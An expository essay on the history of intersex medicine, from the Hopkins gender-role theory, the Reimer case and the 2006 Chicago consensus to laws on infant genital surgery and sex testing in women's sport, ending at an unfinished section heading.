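At Johns Hopkins, the paediatrician Lawson Wilkins specialised in congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH). Sandra Eder's *How the Clinic Made Gender* describes one of his patients, Mary, who was born in December 1948 with unusual genitals, could not retain salt and seemed unlikely to survive. Other XX children with CAH survived but looked increasingly male as they grew. Wilkins let many of them live as boys because he cared more about whether a child could function socially than about the child's ovaries.

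Wilkins changed his advice after he began giving these children cortisone. In an interview for Giddy's *Between the Pages*, Eder explains that Wilkins now thought they should live as girls, because the drug would stop them from looking masculine. Their chromosomes and ovaries were the same as before.

Wilkins wanted evidence on how such children fared, so he hired the psychologist John Money and two psychiatrists, the married couple Joan and John Hampson. They published their main findings in five papers in 1955 and 1956. In 1961 the Hampsons reported on an enlarged series of more than 110 patients in *The Ontogenesis of Sexual Behavior in Man*.

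In most people, sex traits and upbringing agree, so nobody can tell which one makes a girl think of herself as a girl. The team therefore looked for patients in whom a trait conflicted with the sex of upbringing, and checked which of the two matched the patient's "gender role". They defined gender role as "all those things that a person says or does" to show that he or she is a boy or man, or a girl or woman. They judged it from mannerisms, play, casual talk, dreams, erotic life and answers to direct questions. The table gives the results from the 1961 chapter.

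| Trait that conflicted with upbringing | Patients | Patients whose gender role matched their upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes | 20 | 20 |
| Gonads | 30 | 27 |
| Hormones | 31 | 26 |
| Internal reproductive organs | 25 | 22 |
| External genitals | 25 | 23 |

Some patients appear in several rows, and seven people account for all the exceptions. The team also compared 65 patients who shared a diagnosis, 11 of them raised as boys and 54 as girls. All 11 raised as boys had a masculine gender role. Of those raised as girls, 49 had a feminine gender role and five were ambivalent. Hampson and Hampson concluded that people are psychologically neutral at birth and become masculine or feminine through experience, much as a newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first moving creature it sees.

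The figures support a weaker claim better than this one. Many patients had some traits that conflicted with their upbringing and others that matched it. Of the 31 patients in the hormone row, 21 were girls with CAH, who had masculinised genitals but also ovaries and a uterus. Nine of the 30 in the gonad row had testes and male chromosomes, but their genitals looked female and they were raised as girls. The researchers who proposed the theory also judged the patients' gender roles.

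The most striking cases were seven people with ovaries whose parents had raised them as boys, and who all had a masculine gender role. They show that chromosomes and ovaries alone do not fix a person's sense of self. But these seven had also developed masculinised genitals before birth, and the hormones that caused this may also have affected their brains. Milton Diamond, a biologist who had studied the effects of androgens on guinea pigs, raised this possibility in 1965, in an article that his own bibliography lists as the first to criticise the theory. He accepted that people with intersex traits could adapt to very different upbringings, but objected that this did not show that typical children start out neutral, since Money and the Hampsons had no data on typical children.

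### The Hopkins protocol

The team also wanted to know how late a child could safely change sex. They had followed 12 patients for six and a half to 20 years after a change. Four of the five who changed before their first birthday were psychologically healthy, compared with one of the seven who changed later. The fifth early patient was a girl in a chaotic family who heard repeated remarks about the time "when you were a boy". The team inferred that gender role forms largely in the first two or three years. Twelve patients are a small basis for such a rule, and those who changed late may have done so because they were already unhappy.

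Under the protocol that grew out of this work, doctors were to choose a sex as soon as they could, and no later than about 18 to 24 months of age. Surgeons were to make the genitals look typical of that sex while the child was still small. Doctors would later prescribe hormones if the child's own would cause no changes at puberty, or changes that did not match that sex. Parents and staff were to show no doubt about the decision. According to EBSCO's *Intersex conditions*, doctors often did not tell the children that they were intersex. Many learned of their operations only as adults.

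Eder reports that this approach remained almost unchallenged as the standard of care until the 1990s. According to Griffiths, some historians call it a radical departure, while others stress its continuity with earlier surgery and psychology. Broster's records support the second view, since he was already operating routinely and taking his patients' wishes into account. But he mostly treated adults, who could say what they wanted. The Hopkins doctors made the same kind of decision for infants, relying on a theory of development instead of the patient's own account.

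The team used "gender role" for what upbringing was supposed to produce, because "sex" already covered chromosomes, gonads and genitals. In *The Birth of Gender* (2013), Eder traces the term to these studies and describes it as a practical tool for deciding how intersex children should live. Psychologists in the 1960s increasingly spoke of "gender identity", and hospitals used the idea in new clinics for transgender patients. Feminists took it up in the 1970s and argued that people could unlearn roles they had learned.

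The Hopkins team did not aim to reform gender roles. They judged girls partly by whether they were gentle, domestic and keen to marry, and regarded heterosexuality as a sign of good adjustment. They also believed that a gender role, once learned, was permanent. This belief made the protocol urgent and meant that the distinction between sex and gender could justify altering a child's body, although the same distinction could later justify leaving people alone.

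### Why the protocol made sense to doctors

The doctors were responding to real problems. A baby with salt-losing CAH could die within weeks, so doctors needed to diagnose babies with ambiguous genitals quickly. Parents also needed an answer, and Hampson and Hampson noted how hard it was for them to keep calling their baby "it". A doctor who chose a sex and sounded confident spared the family months of uncertainty. The new approach was also kinder to women who, like Sophie V., would once have been told that their testes made them men.

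The case for operating on the genitals was weaker. Salt loss requires medicine, not surgery, and the team's own results showed that a child could develop a settled gender role without an operation. The 25 patients in the last row of the table had lived for at least eight years, and one for 47, with genitals that were ambiguous or contradicted their upbringing. All but two had a gender role that matched their upbringing.

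Hampson and Hampson warned that this did not mean such patients were untroubled. Many showed some psychological ill health, and visible contradictions in the body caused more distress than anything else. The doctors feared that a child who looked different would grow up ashamed and excluded, and thought surgery could prevent it. But when girls and women with CAH said what they most wanted to change, they nearly always named their body hair, which hormone treatment could help with and genital surgery could not. An enlarged clitoris and a deep voice mattered less to them.

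### Measuring newborns

In *The Medical Construction of Gender* (1990), the psychologist Suzanne Kessler examined how specialists applied this approach to newborns. By then they could test chromosomes and hormones, and she expected these to carry the most weight, since people usually take them to be a person's real sex. But the specialists often gave priority to whether a penis was the "correct" length or a vagina had enough capacity. Kessler's later book, *Lessons from the Intersexed*, draws on interviews with paediatric surgeons and endocrinologists (hormone specialists). She argues that by altering a baby's body and presenting the result as normal, they maintained two sex categories that seemed objective.

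Doctors came to consider a newborn's penis adequate if it measured at least 2.5 centimetres when stretched, and a clitoris too large if it was longer than 0.9 centimetres, or 1 centimetre in some accounts. Lengths between these limits, a range of about a centimetre and a half, were not acceptable for either sex.

Doctors treated a baby in that range according to its chromosomes. If a newborn with an organ 2 centimetres long was XX, doctors would call the organ an oversized clitoris, have a surgeon reduce it, and advise the parents to raise a girl. If the newborn was XY, they would call it an inadequate penis. A surgeon would remove it, usually along with the testes, and construct a vulva, and the parents would again raise a girl. An XY baby with an organ of 2.6 centimetres would remain a boy, although his chromosomes and testes might be no different from those of a baby just below the limit.

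This was largely because surgeons found it easier to construct a vulva and vagina than a working penis, so they recommended the sex they could build. Dreger points out that doctors were classifying infants by their future ability to have sexual intercourse. The Hopkins patient series did not establish a minimum penis length for a boy. When doctors later followed up adults born with very small penises, most were satisfied with their gender, whether they had been raised as boys or girls.

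By then, gonads counted for so little in assigning sex that surgeons would remove healthy testes to make a body fit the sex they had chosen. Diamond (1996) quotes a colleague, Zucker, who credited Money with correcting "the tyranny of the gonads". Diamond replied that someone should now correct the "tyranny of the environment".

### David Reimer

The best-known evidence for the Hopkins theory came from David Reimer, who was not intersex. He was an identical twin with XY chromosomes and typical male genitals. In 1966, when he was eight months old, a doctor accidentally burned off his penis during a circumcision. His parents consulted specialists at Johns Hopkins. In 1967, according to Human Rights Watch, Money advised raising him as a girl. The family decided to do so when he was 17 months old, and when he was 21 months old, surgeons removed his testes and began reconstructing his genitals.

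The comparison was persuasive because the twins had the same genes and had shared a womb, but one would be raised as a boy and the other as a girl. Money followed the girl until she was nine and reported that she had developed a female identity, despite some "tomboyish" traits. Doctors cited the case as proof that the same approach would work for intersex children. According to John Colapinto's *The True Story of John / Joan* (1997), feminists in the 1970s also cited it as proof that differences between men and women come from culture.

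Diamond questioned these reports in 1982, after a BBC follow-up, but they remained influential for another 15 years. In 1997 he and the psychiatrist Keith Sigmundson published *Sex Reassignment at Birth*, for which they interviewed Reimer as an adult. Dreger retells their findings in *"Ambiguous Sex"—or Ambivalent Medicine?* (1998). Reimer had never been comfortable as a girl. When doctors prescribed him oestrogen at 12, he secretly threw it away. At 14, depressed, he asked his father for the truth, and later recalled that when he heard it "everything clicked". He went back to living as a boy, had his breasts removed, and over the next two years had several operations to make his genitals look more male. He later married a woman and adopted her children. He killed himself in 2004, aged 38 (*The Happy Trail*, The Puget Sound Trail).

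Diamond and Sigmundson concluded that typical humans are not neutral at birth but biased towards one sex. The case is good evidence against the claim that any child can grow up as either sex, because one clear failure refutes a claim about everyone. A single case can't show how strong the bias is or how often it would prevail. Gearhart and Rock, in *Total ablation of the penis after circumcision with electrocautery*, had described four other boys who lost the penis and then had feminising surgery. They reported good cosmetic results and no incontinence, and called the long-term results "particularly gratifying" in two of the four. These findings would have reassured a surgeon, but good appearance and bladder control are weak evidence of whether a patient feels like a girl.

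Reimer's experience is much weaker evidence about intersex children. His testes had exposed him to typical male hormones before birth and for 21 months afterwards, and his tissues could respond to them. A child with complete androgen insensitivity cannot respond to these hormones, and an XX child with CAH has ovaries and an unusual supply of androgens. Reimer's parents had also treated him as a boy for well over a year. Whether he accepted or rejected life as a girl, his case could not predict whether a child with a different body would accept it, and doctors should have noticed this when the case seemed to be a success.

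Most evidence about children closer to the protocol's actual patients came from later studies. In May 2000 William Reiner, a psychiatrist and urologist at Johns Hopkins, reported on XY children born with a tiny penis or none, whom doctors had reassigned as girls. The Scientist's *Reevaluating Sex Reassignment* quotes his conclusion that a male gender identity can develop without a penis. Like Reimer, these children had typical male hormones before birth, and their outcomes resembled his. A review published in 2005, *Gender identity outcome in female-raised 46,XY persons with penile agenesis, cloacal exstrophy*, still called such reassignments "highly controversial" because researchers disagreed about how far biology shapes gender identity.

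Upbringing predicted gender much more reliably in people whose bodies respond weakly to androgens. Of 99 people with partial androgen insensitivity, nine later changed gender, and the other 90 stayed in the sex doctors had chosen for them at birth.

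## Intersex care since the first protests of 1996

Secrecy was part of the Hopkins protocol, and for decades few of its patients could compare their experiences. In 1993 Cheryl Chase founded the Intersex Society of North America (ISNA) to bring them together. Doctors had first declared Chase a boy, then decided when she was about 18 months old that she was a girl, and removed her clitoris. She learned this as an adult from her medical records.

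ISNA accepted that parents and doctors should classify a baby as a boy or a girl soon after birth, knowing that they might be wrong, but it objected to the surgery that came with the choice. The Hopkins doctors had combined the two because they thought a girl needed genitals that looked like a girl's. ISNA wanted to separate them because a family can change a name or a birth certificate later but cannot undo an operation.

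On 26 October 1996 activists protested in Boston, where the American Academy of Pediatrics was holding its annual conference. *Thirty years later* (Khoza-Jali and Madlingozi, 2026) describes them as opposing cosmetic genital surgery on infants and the secrecy and shame that made it possible. It was the first public protest by intersex people, and campaigners now mark the date as Intersex Awareness Day.

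Doctors could fairly reply that the protesters were not a representative sample, since satisfied patients do not join protest groups. But hospitals had few long-term studies of their own to compare with the protesters' accounts.

### The Chicago statement of 2006

In 2005 two societies of children's hormone specialists, one European and one North American, called a conference in Chicago. The North American society was named after Lawson Wilkins, who had hired the Hopkins team. Fifty experts worked in groups to answer set questions from the published research, and the conference then agreed on a common text, published as *Consensus Statement on Management of Intersex Disorders* (Lee, Houk and colleagues, 2006). Chase attended as one of two patient advocates.

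The statement defined "disorders of sex development" (DSD) as inborn conditions in which chromosomal, gonadal or anatomical sex is atypical. It dropped "intersex" and the older labels because patients could find the terms insulting and parents and doctors found them confusing.

The statement also grouped conditions by chromosomes instead of gonads, as sex-chromosome DSD, 46,XY DSD or 46,XX DSD. A woman with complete androgen insensitivity, whom the nineteenth-century scheme called a "male pseudohermaphrodite", now had a 46,XY DSD, a term that describes her chromosomes without calling her male. The new scheme split people with both ovarian and testicular tissue, who once had their own category, across all three groups. The statement advised doctors not to mention chromosomes needlessly, and to use descriptive names such as "androgen insensitivity syndrome" where they could.

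Its advice on care departed from the Hopkins protocol in several ways. It said that experts should examine a newborn before anyone assigned a sex, and that care should take place in a centre with an experienced team, ideally including hormone specialists, surgeons, psychologists and geneticists. Doctors should speak openly with patients as well as parents, involve them in decisions, and tell them that the condition was not shameful. Support groups could play an important part in care. The Hopkins team had regarded heterosexuality as a sign of good adjustment, but Lee and colleagues wrote that a homosexual orientation did not mean that doctors had chosen the wrong sex.

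The statement also reversed the advice on XY babies with a very small penis, recommending that all of them be raised as boys. Those raised as boys and those raised as girls were about equally content, but the boys needed no surgery and might be able to father children.

Every child was still to be assigned a gender, often without a firm diagnosis. The first tests usually gave a working diagnosis within 48 hours, but laboratories found a specific genetic cause in only about a fifth of cases. Half of XY children with a DSD never got a definite diagnosis.

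The statement changed the advice on surgery less than ISNA wanted. It said that surgeons should consider operating on girls only when the genitals had developed strongly in a male direction, and should put function before appearance. It warned that operating on the clitoris could disturb sensation and orgasm. It reported a general feeling among specialists that cosmetic surgery in the first year relieved parents and helped them to bond with the baby, but noted that systematic evidence for this was lacking. It also found too little evidence to abandon early surgery to separate the vagina and urethra in girls born with a single opening for both.

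Both sides agreed that the evidence was thin, but they disagreed over who had to produce it. The specialists wanted to continue an established operation until someone showed that waiting was better, while ISNA wanted surgeons to wait until there was evidence that operating early was better. Much of the later argument, including over legal bans, is still about who has to provide that evidence.

According to *Recommendations for 46,XY Disorders/Differences of Sex Development Across Two Decades*, a study of how North American doctors' views have changed, specialists updated the 2006 statement in 2016. They again favoured raising boys with a very small penis as boys. For partial androgen insensitivity, for which the 2006 text had no firm rule, they suggested giving the baby testosterone to see whether the penis grew, together with a genetic test.

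Advice on removing testes has also become more cautious, at least for some conditions. In 2006 Lee and colleagues said that women with androgen insensitivity should have their testes removed to prevent cancer, though families could wait until adolescence because the earliest reported cancer was at 14. *Guidance for shared decision-making regarding orchiectomy in individuals with differences of sex* (2025) covers a related condition, 17β-HSD3 deficiency, in which the testes make too little testosterone before birth. Most XY children with this condition look female and are raised as girls, but at puberty their voices deepen and their muscles grow. Removing the testes in childhood prevents those changes, even for children who would have welcomed them. The guidance recommends that doctors, parents and patients decide together whether to operate.

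### Disorder, difference or intersex

Many of the people the new term described disliked it, although it was meant to be kinder than the old ones. The word "disorder" implies something a doctor should correct, and the protesters argued that their bodies did not need correcting. InterAction (2025) describes the objection as a conflict between two models. In the clinical model, people with intersex variations are females or males with disorders that doctors must fix so that they will fit into their families and society. In the socio-legal model, they are "sex diverse". InterAction points out that each model produces its own data. Australian health records contain diagnosis codes and billing codes for procedures, so they would not show how someone who had no treatment had fared.

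Some people preferred a medical name to "intersex". In *Intersexuality/Differences of Sex Development through the Discourse of Intersex People, Their Relatives*, Moreno-Begines, Arroyo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed twelve people in Spain: four with intersex conditions, three relatives and five professionals. People with androgen insensitivity and their relatives thought "DSD" implied a disease and preferred "intersex". Those affected by Klinefelter syndrome, Turner syndrome or congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) preferred the name of the specific diagnosis and considered it a medical condition. A relative of someone with CAH disliked "intersex" because "it seems to refer to something weird".

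Twelve volunteers cannot show how common either view is, but the split makes sense. Classic CAH can be fatal without lifelong medication, so "disorder" is an accurate word for at least part of it. Complete androgen insensitivity usually needs no urgent treatment, and many women with it are harmed mainly by what other people do or conceal.

The dispute over the name has produced compromises but no agreed term. Besides "differences of sex development", some doctors now say "variations", and the British government chose "variations in sex characteristics". *Management of andrological disorders from childhood and adolescence to transition age*, a set of Italian guidelines, describes the name as still controversial but keeps the grouping by chromosomes.

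### How often the assigned sex proved wrong

The Chicago statement summarized what researchers then knew about whether people kept the sex that doctors had chosen for them. Whether they did depended heavily on their condition.

| Condition | Raised as | Later outcome, according to Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete androgen insensitivity | girls | all identified as female |
| CAH with XX chromosomes | girls | more than 90% identified as female |
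| Cloacal exstrophy (a severe malformation of the lower abdomen and genitals) | girls | about 65% lived as female |
| 5-alpha-reductase deficiency, with a male-type puberty | girls | about 60% lived as male |
| 5-alpha-reductase deficiency | boys | all lived as male |
| Partial androgen insensitivity, some faults in making androgens, partial gonadal dysgenesis | either | about 25% dissatisfied with the sex of rearing |

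These percentages come from small groups of patients with rare conditions, and the rows measure different things. Far more people with partial androgen insensitivity were dissatisfied than changed gender, for example. "All" in the first row is slightly too strong, because there are two known reports of a male identity.

Even so, no single rule fits the cases in the table. XY children raised as girls were nearly always content if their bodies could not respond to androgens, but most changed gender if they went through a male-type puberty. Lee and colleagues found that chromosomes, exposure to androgens before birth, the appearance of the genitals and the assigned sex were all poor predictors of which individuals would be dissatisfied.

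Uncertainty about a child's later gender matters more for surgery than for registration. A child with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency who is raised as a girl and later lives as a man can change his documents, but if surgeons reduced his phallus and removed his testes in infancy, he has lost tissue he would have wanted. Girls with CAH are much more likely to go on living as women, which is one reason surgeons defend early operations most firmly in that group.

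### Sensation and repeat operations

Genital surgery may leave a child worse off even if the child keeps the assigned sex. In *The effect of clitoral surgery on sexual outcome in individuals who have intersex conditions* (2003), Minto, Liao and colleagues surveyed 39 adults born with ambiguous genitals who were living as women. Of the 28 who had been sexually active, 18 had had clitoral surgery. Seven of those 18 could not reach orgasm, compared with none of the ten without surgery. Fourteen of the 18 took little pleasure in touch, compared with two of the ten.

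The difference is large, but the groups are very small and the women were not randomly assigned to them. Surgeons would have been more likely to operate on women whose genitals looked most male, and those women may have differed in other ways. Surgeons say that newer methods spare the nerves, which may be true, but a girl who had one of those operations in 2006 only turned 20 in 2026, so good evidence from adults is bound to come late.

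Creighton, Minto and Steele, from the same group of London doctors, had earlier examined 44 adolescents who had had feminising surgery as children. They reported in 2001 that all but one needed further treatment for appearance, tampon use or intercourse. Surgeons had planned a single operation for 26 of the patients, and 23 of those needed more major surgery. Defenders of early surgery expected some of this, and the Chicago statement says that surgeons will need to refine their work at puberty. But if a girl must have an operation in her teens anyway, avoiding one at that age is a weak reason to operate in infancy.

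Moreno-Begines and colleagues cite research in which half the parents of intersex children regretted choosing early surgery. But in their own interviews, a relative of someone with congenital adrenal hyperplasia was sure that she would do the same again and called the result "fantastic".

### Whether surgery became rarer

The Chicago authors had the impression that parents were becoming less inclined to choose surgery for mild enlargement of the clitoris. *Psychosocial Support for Parents, Infants, Children, and Adolescents with Variations of Sex* (2024), a survey of care across Europe, notes that people have claimed since the 1980s that the frequency of such interventions was changing, but that clinical data have not supported these claims. The survey also finds no consensus on when or how surgeons should operate, or on how to judge the results.

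Few countries publish figures that could answer the question. In Australia, campaigners used freedom-of-information requests to get hospital documents on the treatment of intersex children from 2018 to 2023. Morgan Carpenter says in *The Missing Voice report* that the documents show children are still at risk of harm and unnecessary interventions. He works for InterAction and wrote part of the analysis, so he is not a neutral reader, but the records came from the hospitals and date from more than a decade after the Chicago statement.

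### The British call for evidence

In January 2019 the British government asked people with variations in sex characteristics about their lives. The Government Equalities Office's *Variations in Sex Characteristics Call For Evidence* defined these variations broadly, listing hypospadias (a urethral opening that is not at the tip of the penis), Klinefelter syndrome and Turner syndrome as well as CAH and androgen insensitivity.

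The results took seven years to appear. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Smith, told Parliament that the government was still assessing whether the information was relevant (Parallel Parliament, *Intersex*, 2026). The report came out that summer with a disclaimer that it does not reflect current policy or the latest evidence, and that the responsible office does not guarantee its accuracy, completeness or usefulness (reproduced in Travis, Garland and colleagues, *Intersex Awareness Day 2026*, 2026).

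On 26 October 2026, thirty years after the Boston protest, intersex people, charities and academics summarised the main figures in an *Open Letter* (2026) to the Prime Minister:

- 87 per cent of respondents had undergone medical procedures. About half had had genital interventions, and about a third had had their gonads removed.
- 70 per cent of the interventions began before the age of 18, and almost 20 per cent before the age of two.
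- Fewer than a third of respondents felt that they had given informed consent.
- 80.6 per cent had further procedures, and more than two thirds had to repeat the same one.
- Only 40 per cent learned the truth about their bodies from doctors. The rest found out in other ways.
- Doctors had chosen the sex that matched the person's identity only about two thirds of the time.

Travis and colleagues, legal scholars and sociologists who also signed the letter, add that 65 per cent of those who had surgery said they could not give informed consent, though they call the sample small.

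Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not describe everyone with such a condition. People who have done badly have more reason to fill in a long government questionnaire. People who do not know that they have a variation, including most men with XXY chromosomes, could not answer. A mismatch in about a third of cases is far above the rate clinics found for CAH or complete androgen insensitivity, so people with the wrong assignment were probably much more likely to reply. The survey also provides little information about recent practice, because anyone who was 14 or older in 2019 was born before the Chicago statement.

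Because the sample was selected, the figures are better evidence of what happened than of how often it happened. They can still show that British doctors removed people's gonads and left them to find out some other way. The Chicago consensus statement had already recommended in 2006 that doctors be open with patients.

### Laws and their exceptions

Some legislatures acted without waiting for better evidence, beginning with Malta in 2015. Its law forbids surgery or sex-assignment treatment on a child's sex characteristics if it can wait until the child is able to consent. In exceptional cases, a team of specialists and the parents may agree to go ahead, but not for social reasons. Travis and colleagues name Portugal, Iceland, Germany, Greece, Kenya and Spain as other countries that have tried to prohibit such operations.

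A 2021 German law bars parents from consenting to treatment whose only purpose is to make the body of a child with a variation of sex development look typically male or female. They may consent to other surgery that could have this effect only if it cannot wait until the child can decide. The surgery usually also needs approval from a family court, which presumes that an operation is in the child's interests if an expert panel supports it. In an emergency, doctors need not wait for the court.

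Because of these exceptions, the law's effect depends on how closely panels and courts examine the reasons they are given. A surgeon who operates to prevent urinary infections has a medical purpose, even if the operation also changes how a girl looks. Which children the law protects also depends on who counts as having a variation, a question that is also disputed in counts of intersex people. *Short-Term Impact of Newly Imposed Legal Restriction on DSD Surgery in Children*, a German study from 2024, notes that specialists lack basic agreement on which diagnoses the term DSD covers. A clinic that regards a boy's hypospadias as an ordinary defect of the urethra has no reason to ask a court about it.

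Spain's 2023 law bars genital operations on children under 12 unless their health requires them. Children aged 12 to 16 can have one only if they ask for it and are mature enough to consent.

International bodies have pressed in the same direction, mostly without binding force. In 2023 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on Britain to prohibit unnecessary procedures on children who cannot take a meaningful part in the decision. In 2025 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on the equal rights of intersex people. That August, at the Human Rights Council's request, the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2025) reported on discriminatory laws and harmful practices worldwide.

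In *M v France* (2022), an intersex person complained to the European Court of Human Rights about medical treatment in childhood. The court rejected the application on procedural grounds, but accepted that medical interventions on an intersex child without consent could fall under the ban on torture and ill-treatment.

Governments can welcome such texts without doing much about them. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how Britain was responding to the recommendation and whether it would ban interventions without consent. According to Parallel Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron replied that the government was interested to read it and committed to improving intersex people's lives. Public bodies in other countries have proposed something short of a ban. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Ensuring Health and Bodily Integrity* (2021) recommended outside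 approval and limits on treatment without the patient's consent. South Africa's human rights commission has published a guide for parents.

### The case against blanket bans

Many surgeons, and some parents and patients, think that the bans go too far. They stress CAH above all, because most girls with it will identify as female and the risk of choosing the wrong sex is therefore fairly low. The Chicago statement also gave medical reasons for separating the vagina and urethra early: oestrogen in early infancy benefits the tissue, and a single opening can let urine reach the abdomen through the fallopian tubes. Opponents of the bans argue that waiting also has consequences, and that parents, who make every other medical decision for a small child, should make this one too. One relative in the Spanish interviews called it "an abomination" to ban surgery until adulthood. Objections like these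 have stopped legislation. A California bill to delay such operations failed in a state senate committee in 2020, after the state's medical association opposed it.

The medical argument is good for the girls it describes, but it justifies far fewer operations than surgeons have performed. It does not justify reducing a clitoris for appearance, which does nothing for the urinary tract. The risk that a girl with CAH will not identify as female is low, but it may be as high as one in ten. A law with a real medical exception could accommodate most of the argument. Opponents can still reasonably doubt whether judges would decide quickly and well, and there are too few results from Germany or Malta to settle the question.

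The US campaign group interACT argues that surgery on intersex children, often before the age of two, is medically unnecessary and frequently causes sterility and loss of sensation. No federal law restricts these operations. At the end of the Biden presidency, the federal health department published *Advancing Health Equity for Intersex Individuals*, which put the number of intersex Americans at more than five million. Only the broadest counts produce a total that high.

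State legislatures have restricted treatment for transgender minors but exempted intersex children. Tennessee's 2023 law, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2025, forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones so that they can live as a sex other than their own. It allows the same drugs for a "congenital defect", which it defines to include disorders of sex development. Supporters consider this consistent because an intersex child has a bodily condition that a doctor can verify, and many such children need hormones. Without an exemption, a girl with complete gonadal dysgenesis could not get the oestrogen she needs for puberty. But these exemptions depend on the child's diagnosis rather than the child's wishes. A doctor may have to refuse hormones to a 16-year-old who asks for them, but may still perform genital surgery on an infant too young to have a say if the parents agree.

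## Sex testing in elite women's sport

Sports federations have to place every entrant in the men's or the women's event before a competition starts, whereas doctors can leave some questions about a child's sex open for years. Until 1966 international federations relied on a letter from a woman's doctor. Since then they have inspected women's genitals, tested for a second X chromosome and then for the SRY gene, measured testosterone and, from 2025, tested for SRY again.

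Each of these tests classifies athletes by comparing one measurement with a cut-off, and officials use the result to decide who may enter women's events. In the 1960s officials wanted to catch men posing as women. They now want to exclude anyone whose body has benefited from male levels of testosterone, including women who have always thought of themselves as women.

### Certificates and inspections

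The historian Heggie (2010), in *Testing sex and gender in sports; reinventing, reimagining and reconstructing histories*, traces concern about the sex of female athletes to the 1930s. Zdeněk Koubek, a Czechoslovak runner, and Mark Weston, a British thrower who had surgery under Broster, had competed as women before living as men. The American official Avery Brundage cited them when he called for examinations of female competitors. In 1946 the international athletics federation, now World Athletics, began requiring women to provide a medical certificate, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) followed in 1948. Neither organisation defined "woman", so both accepted each country's judgement.

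By the 1960s Soviet and East German women were winning often, and Western officials no longer trusted certificates signed by team doctors. At the 1966 European Championships in Budapest, three female doctors looked at each woman's genitals and other sexual features and used their own judgment of what counted as female. At that year's Commonwealth Games in Jamaica, doctors also examined the women by hand, which one athlete likened to "a grope". The American shot-putter Maren Seidler remembered queuing at the 1967 Pan-American Games in Winnipeg to pull up her shirt and push down her pants in front of three doctors. She also remembered a tiny sprinter who came out believing she had failed because her breasts were too small.

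The inspections were unreliable as well as humiliating. The Polish sprinter Ewa Kłobukowska passed in Budapest, but a year later in Kiev she failed a closer inspection, and officials then gave her an early chromosome test. According to Heggie, she was the first woman officials formally disqualified. Athletes hated the inspections and officials wanted something more scientific, so officials replaced them almost at once.

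Sports bodies had little evidence that men were entering women's events. The usual example is Heinrich Ratjen, who competed for Germany as Dora in the 1936 high jump, supposedly on Nazi orders. Heggie reports that medical records released after his death in 2008 suggest a mistake about his sex, followed by fear and embarrassment, rather than a plot. In *Genes, Gender, Hormones, and Doping in Sport*, Rogol and Pieper (2017) write that neither World Athletics nor the IOC ever found an impostor through its tests.

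### The search for a second X

The next test looked for Barr bodies, the small dark spots that had led doctors to misread Klinefelter and Turner syndromes. A Barr body is a second X chromosome that the cell has switched off. A woman passed if a technician found Barr bodies in cells from inside her cheek, and failed if not.

World Athletics adopted the test in 1967. The IOC tried it on a fifth of the women at the 1968 Winter Olympics in Grenoble. The Austrian skier Erica Schinegger was disqualified there because of the test, and later lived as a man named Erik. The IOC used the test again at that year's Summer Olympics in Mexico City, on all women according to Rogol and Pieper, or on women drawn by lot according to Heggie.

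The Barr body test checked for a second X chromosome, which matters little to how fast anyone runs. Women with complete androgen insensitivity or Turner syndrome failed it, though they get no benefit from male levels of testosterone, and a man with XXY chromosomes would have passed. Murray Barr, for whom the Barr body is named, warned against using the test alone to determine sex.

Heggie found no officially reported failures at the Olympics after 1968, but some may have gone unreported. National teams could test their athletes at home, and a British sports medicine association offered this service from 1970. *The End of Compulsory Gender Verification* (Ospina-Betancurt, Vilain and Martinez-Patiño, 2021) reports that an Olympic official privately put the number of women who failed at one or two per Games between 1968 and 1988. Most of these women retired without explanation. In 1982, the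 Finnish geneticist Albert de la Chapelle asked the IOC to abandon the test. Eduardo Hay, a doctor on its medical committee, replied that the procedure was not absolutely safe but was "a practical and economical one".

### María José Martínez-Patiño

María José Martínez-Patiño, a Spanish hurdler and a co-author of that history, passed the test at the 1983 World Championships in Helsinki and received a "femininity certificate". In 1985 she left it at home when she went to the World University Games in Kobe, so officials tested her again, and she failed. The Spanish team doctor told her to feign an injury, and she watched her event from the stands with a bandaged ankle.

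She had XY chromosomes and androgen insensitivity, so the Helsinki result two years earlier must have been wrong, and a correct test there would have ended her career sooner. The American swimmer Kirsten Wengler failed at the same Games as she did, but officials let Wengler compete, and tests at home later showed that her result was false. Wengler thought they had made an exception because she did not look masculine.

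Martínez-Patiño refused to retire. After she won a race in Spain in January 1986, newspapers around the world reported that she had male chromosomes. The Spanish federation withdrew her scholarship, removed her from her residence and erased her records. De la Chapelle and other scientists took up her case. A Valencia court ordered the federation to pay her 20 million pesetas, and World Athletics reinstated her in 1988. She missed qualifying for the 1992 Olympics by a tenth of a second.

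According to Heggie, supporters of María José Martínez-Patiño's appeal only had to show that chromosomes were a poor proxy for sporting ability in someone whose body could not respond to testosterone, not that every sex test was wrong. World Athletics replaced chromosome tests with a health check by the team doctor in 1988 and ended systematic testing in 1992. It argued that athletes already gave urine samples in front of witnesses and that modern sportswear made disguise difficult.

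### SRY from 1992 to 1999

The IOC kept testing, but from 1992 it looked for DNA from the Y chromosome. It used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until a laboratory can detect it. At the Winter Games in Albertville, technicians first tested for a Y-chromosome sequence other than the SRY gene, then checked the positive samples for SRY. A woman passed if they did not find SRY; otherwise doctors examined her.

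*Sex testing in women's sport* (Camporesi, Mazzucco and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of 2,406 women tested positive at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics and eight of 3,387 at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. In Barcelona, doctors cleared four of the five after physical examinations, and the fifth withdrew. In Atlanta, seven of the eight had partial or complete androgen insensitivity. The eighth was presumed to have 5-alpha-reductase deficiency and had already had her gonads removed. The IOC let all eight compete.

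The Atlanta test gave eight positive results but found no men disguised as women. Several women learned of their condition from the Olympic test. Medical experts and the IOC's own athletes' commission objected, and the IOC ended blanket testing in June 1999, so there was none at the 2000 Games in Sydney. Two doctors who had followed the issue, Genel and Ljungqvist, wrote in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the testing and counselling had cost a great deal "with limited return" and that genetic screening for sex in sport "is history".

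### Eight women in Atlanta

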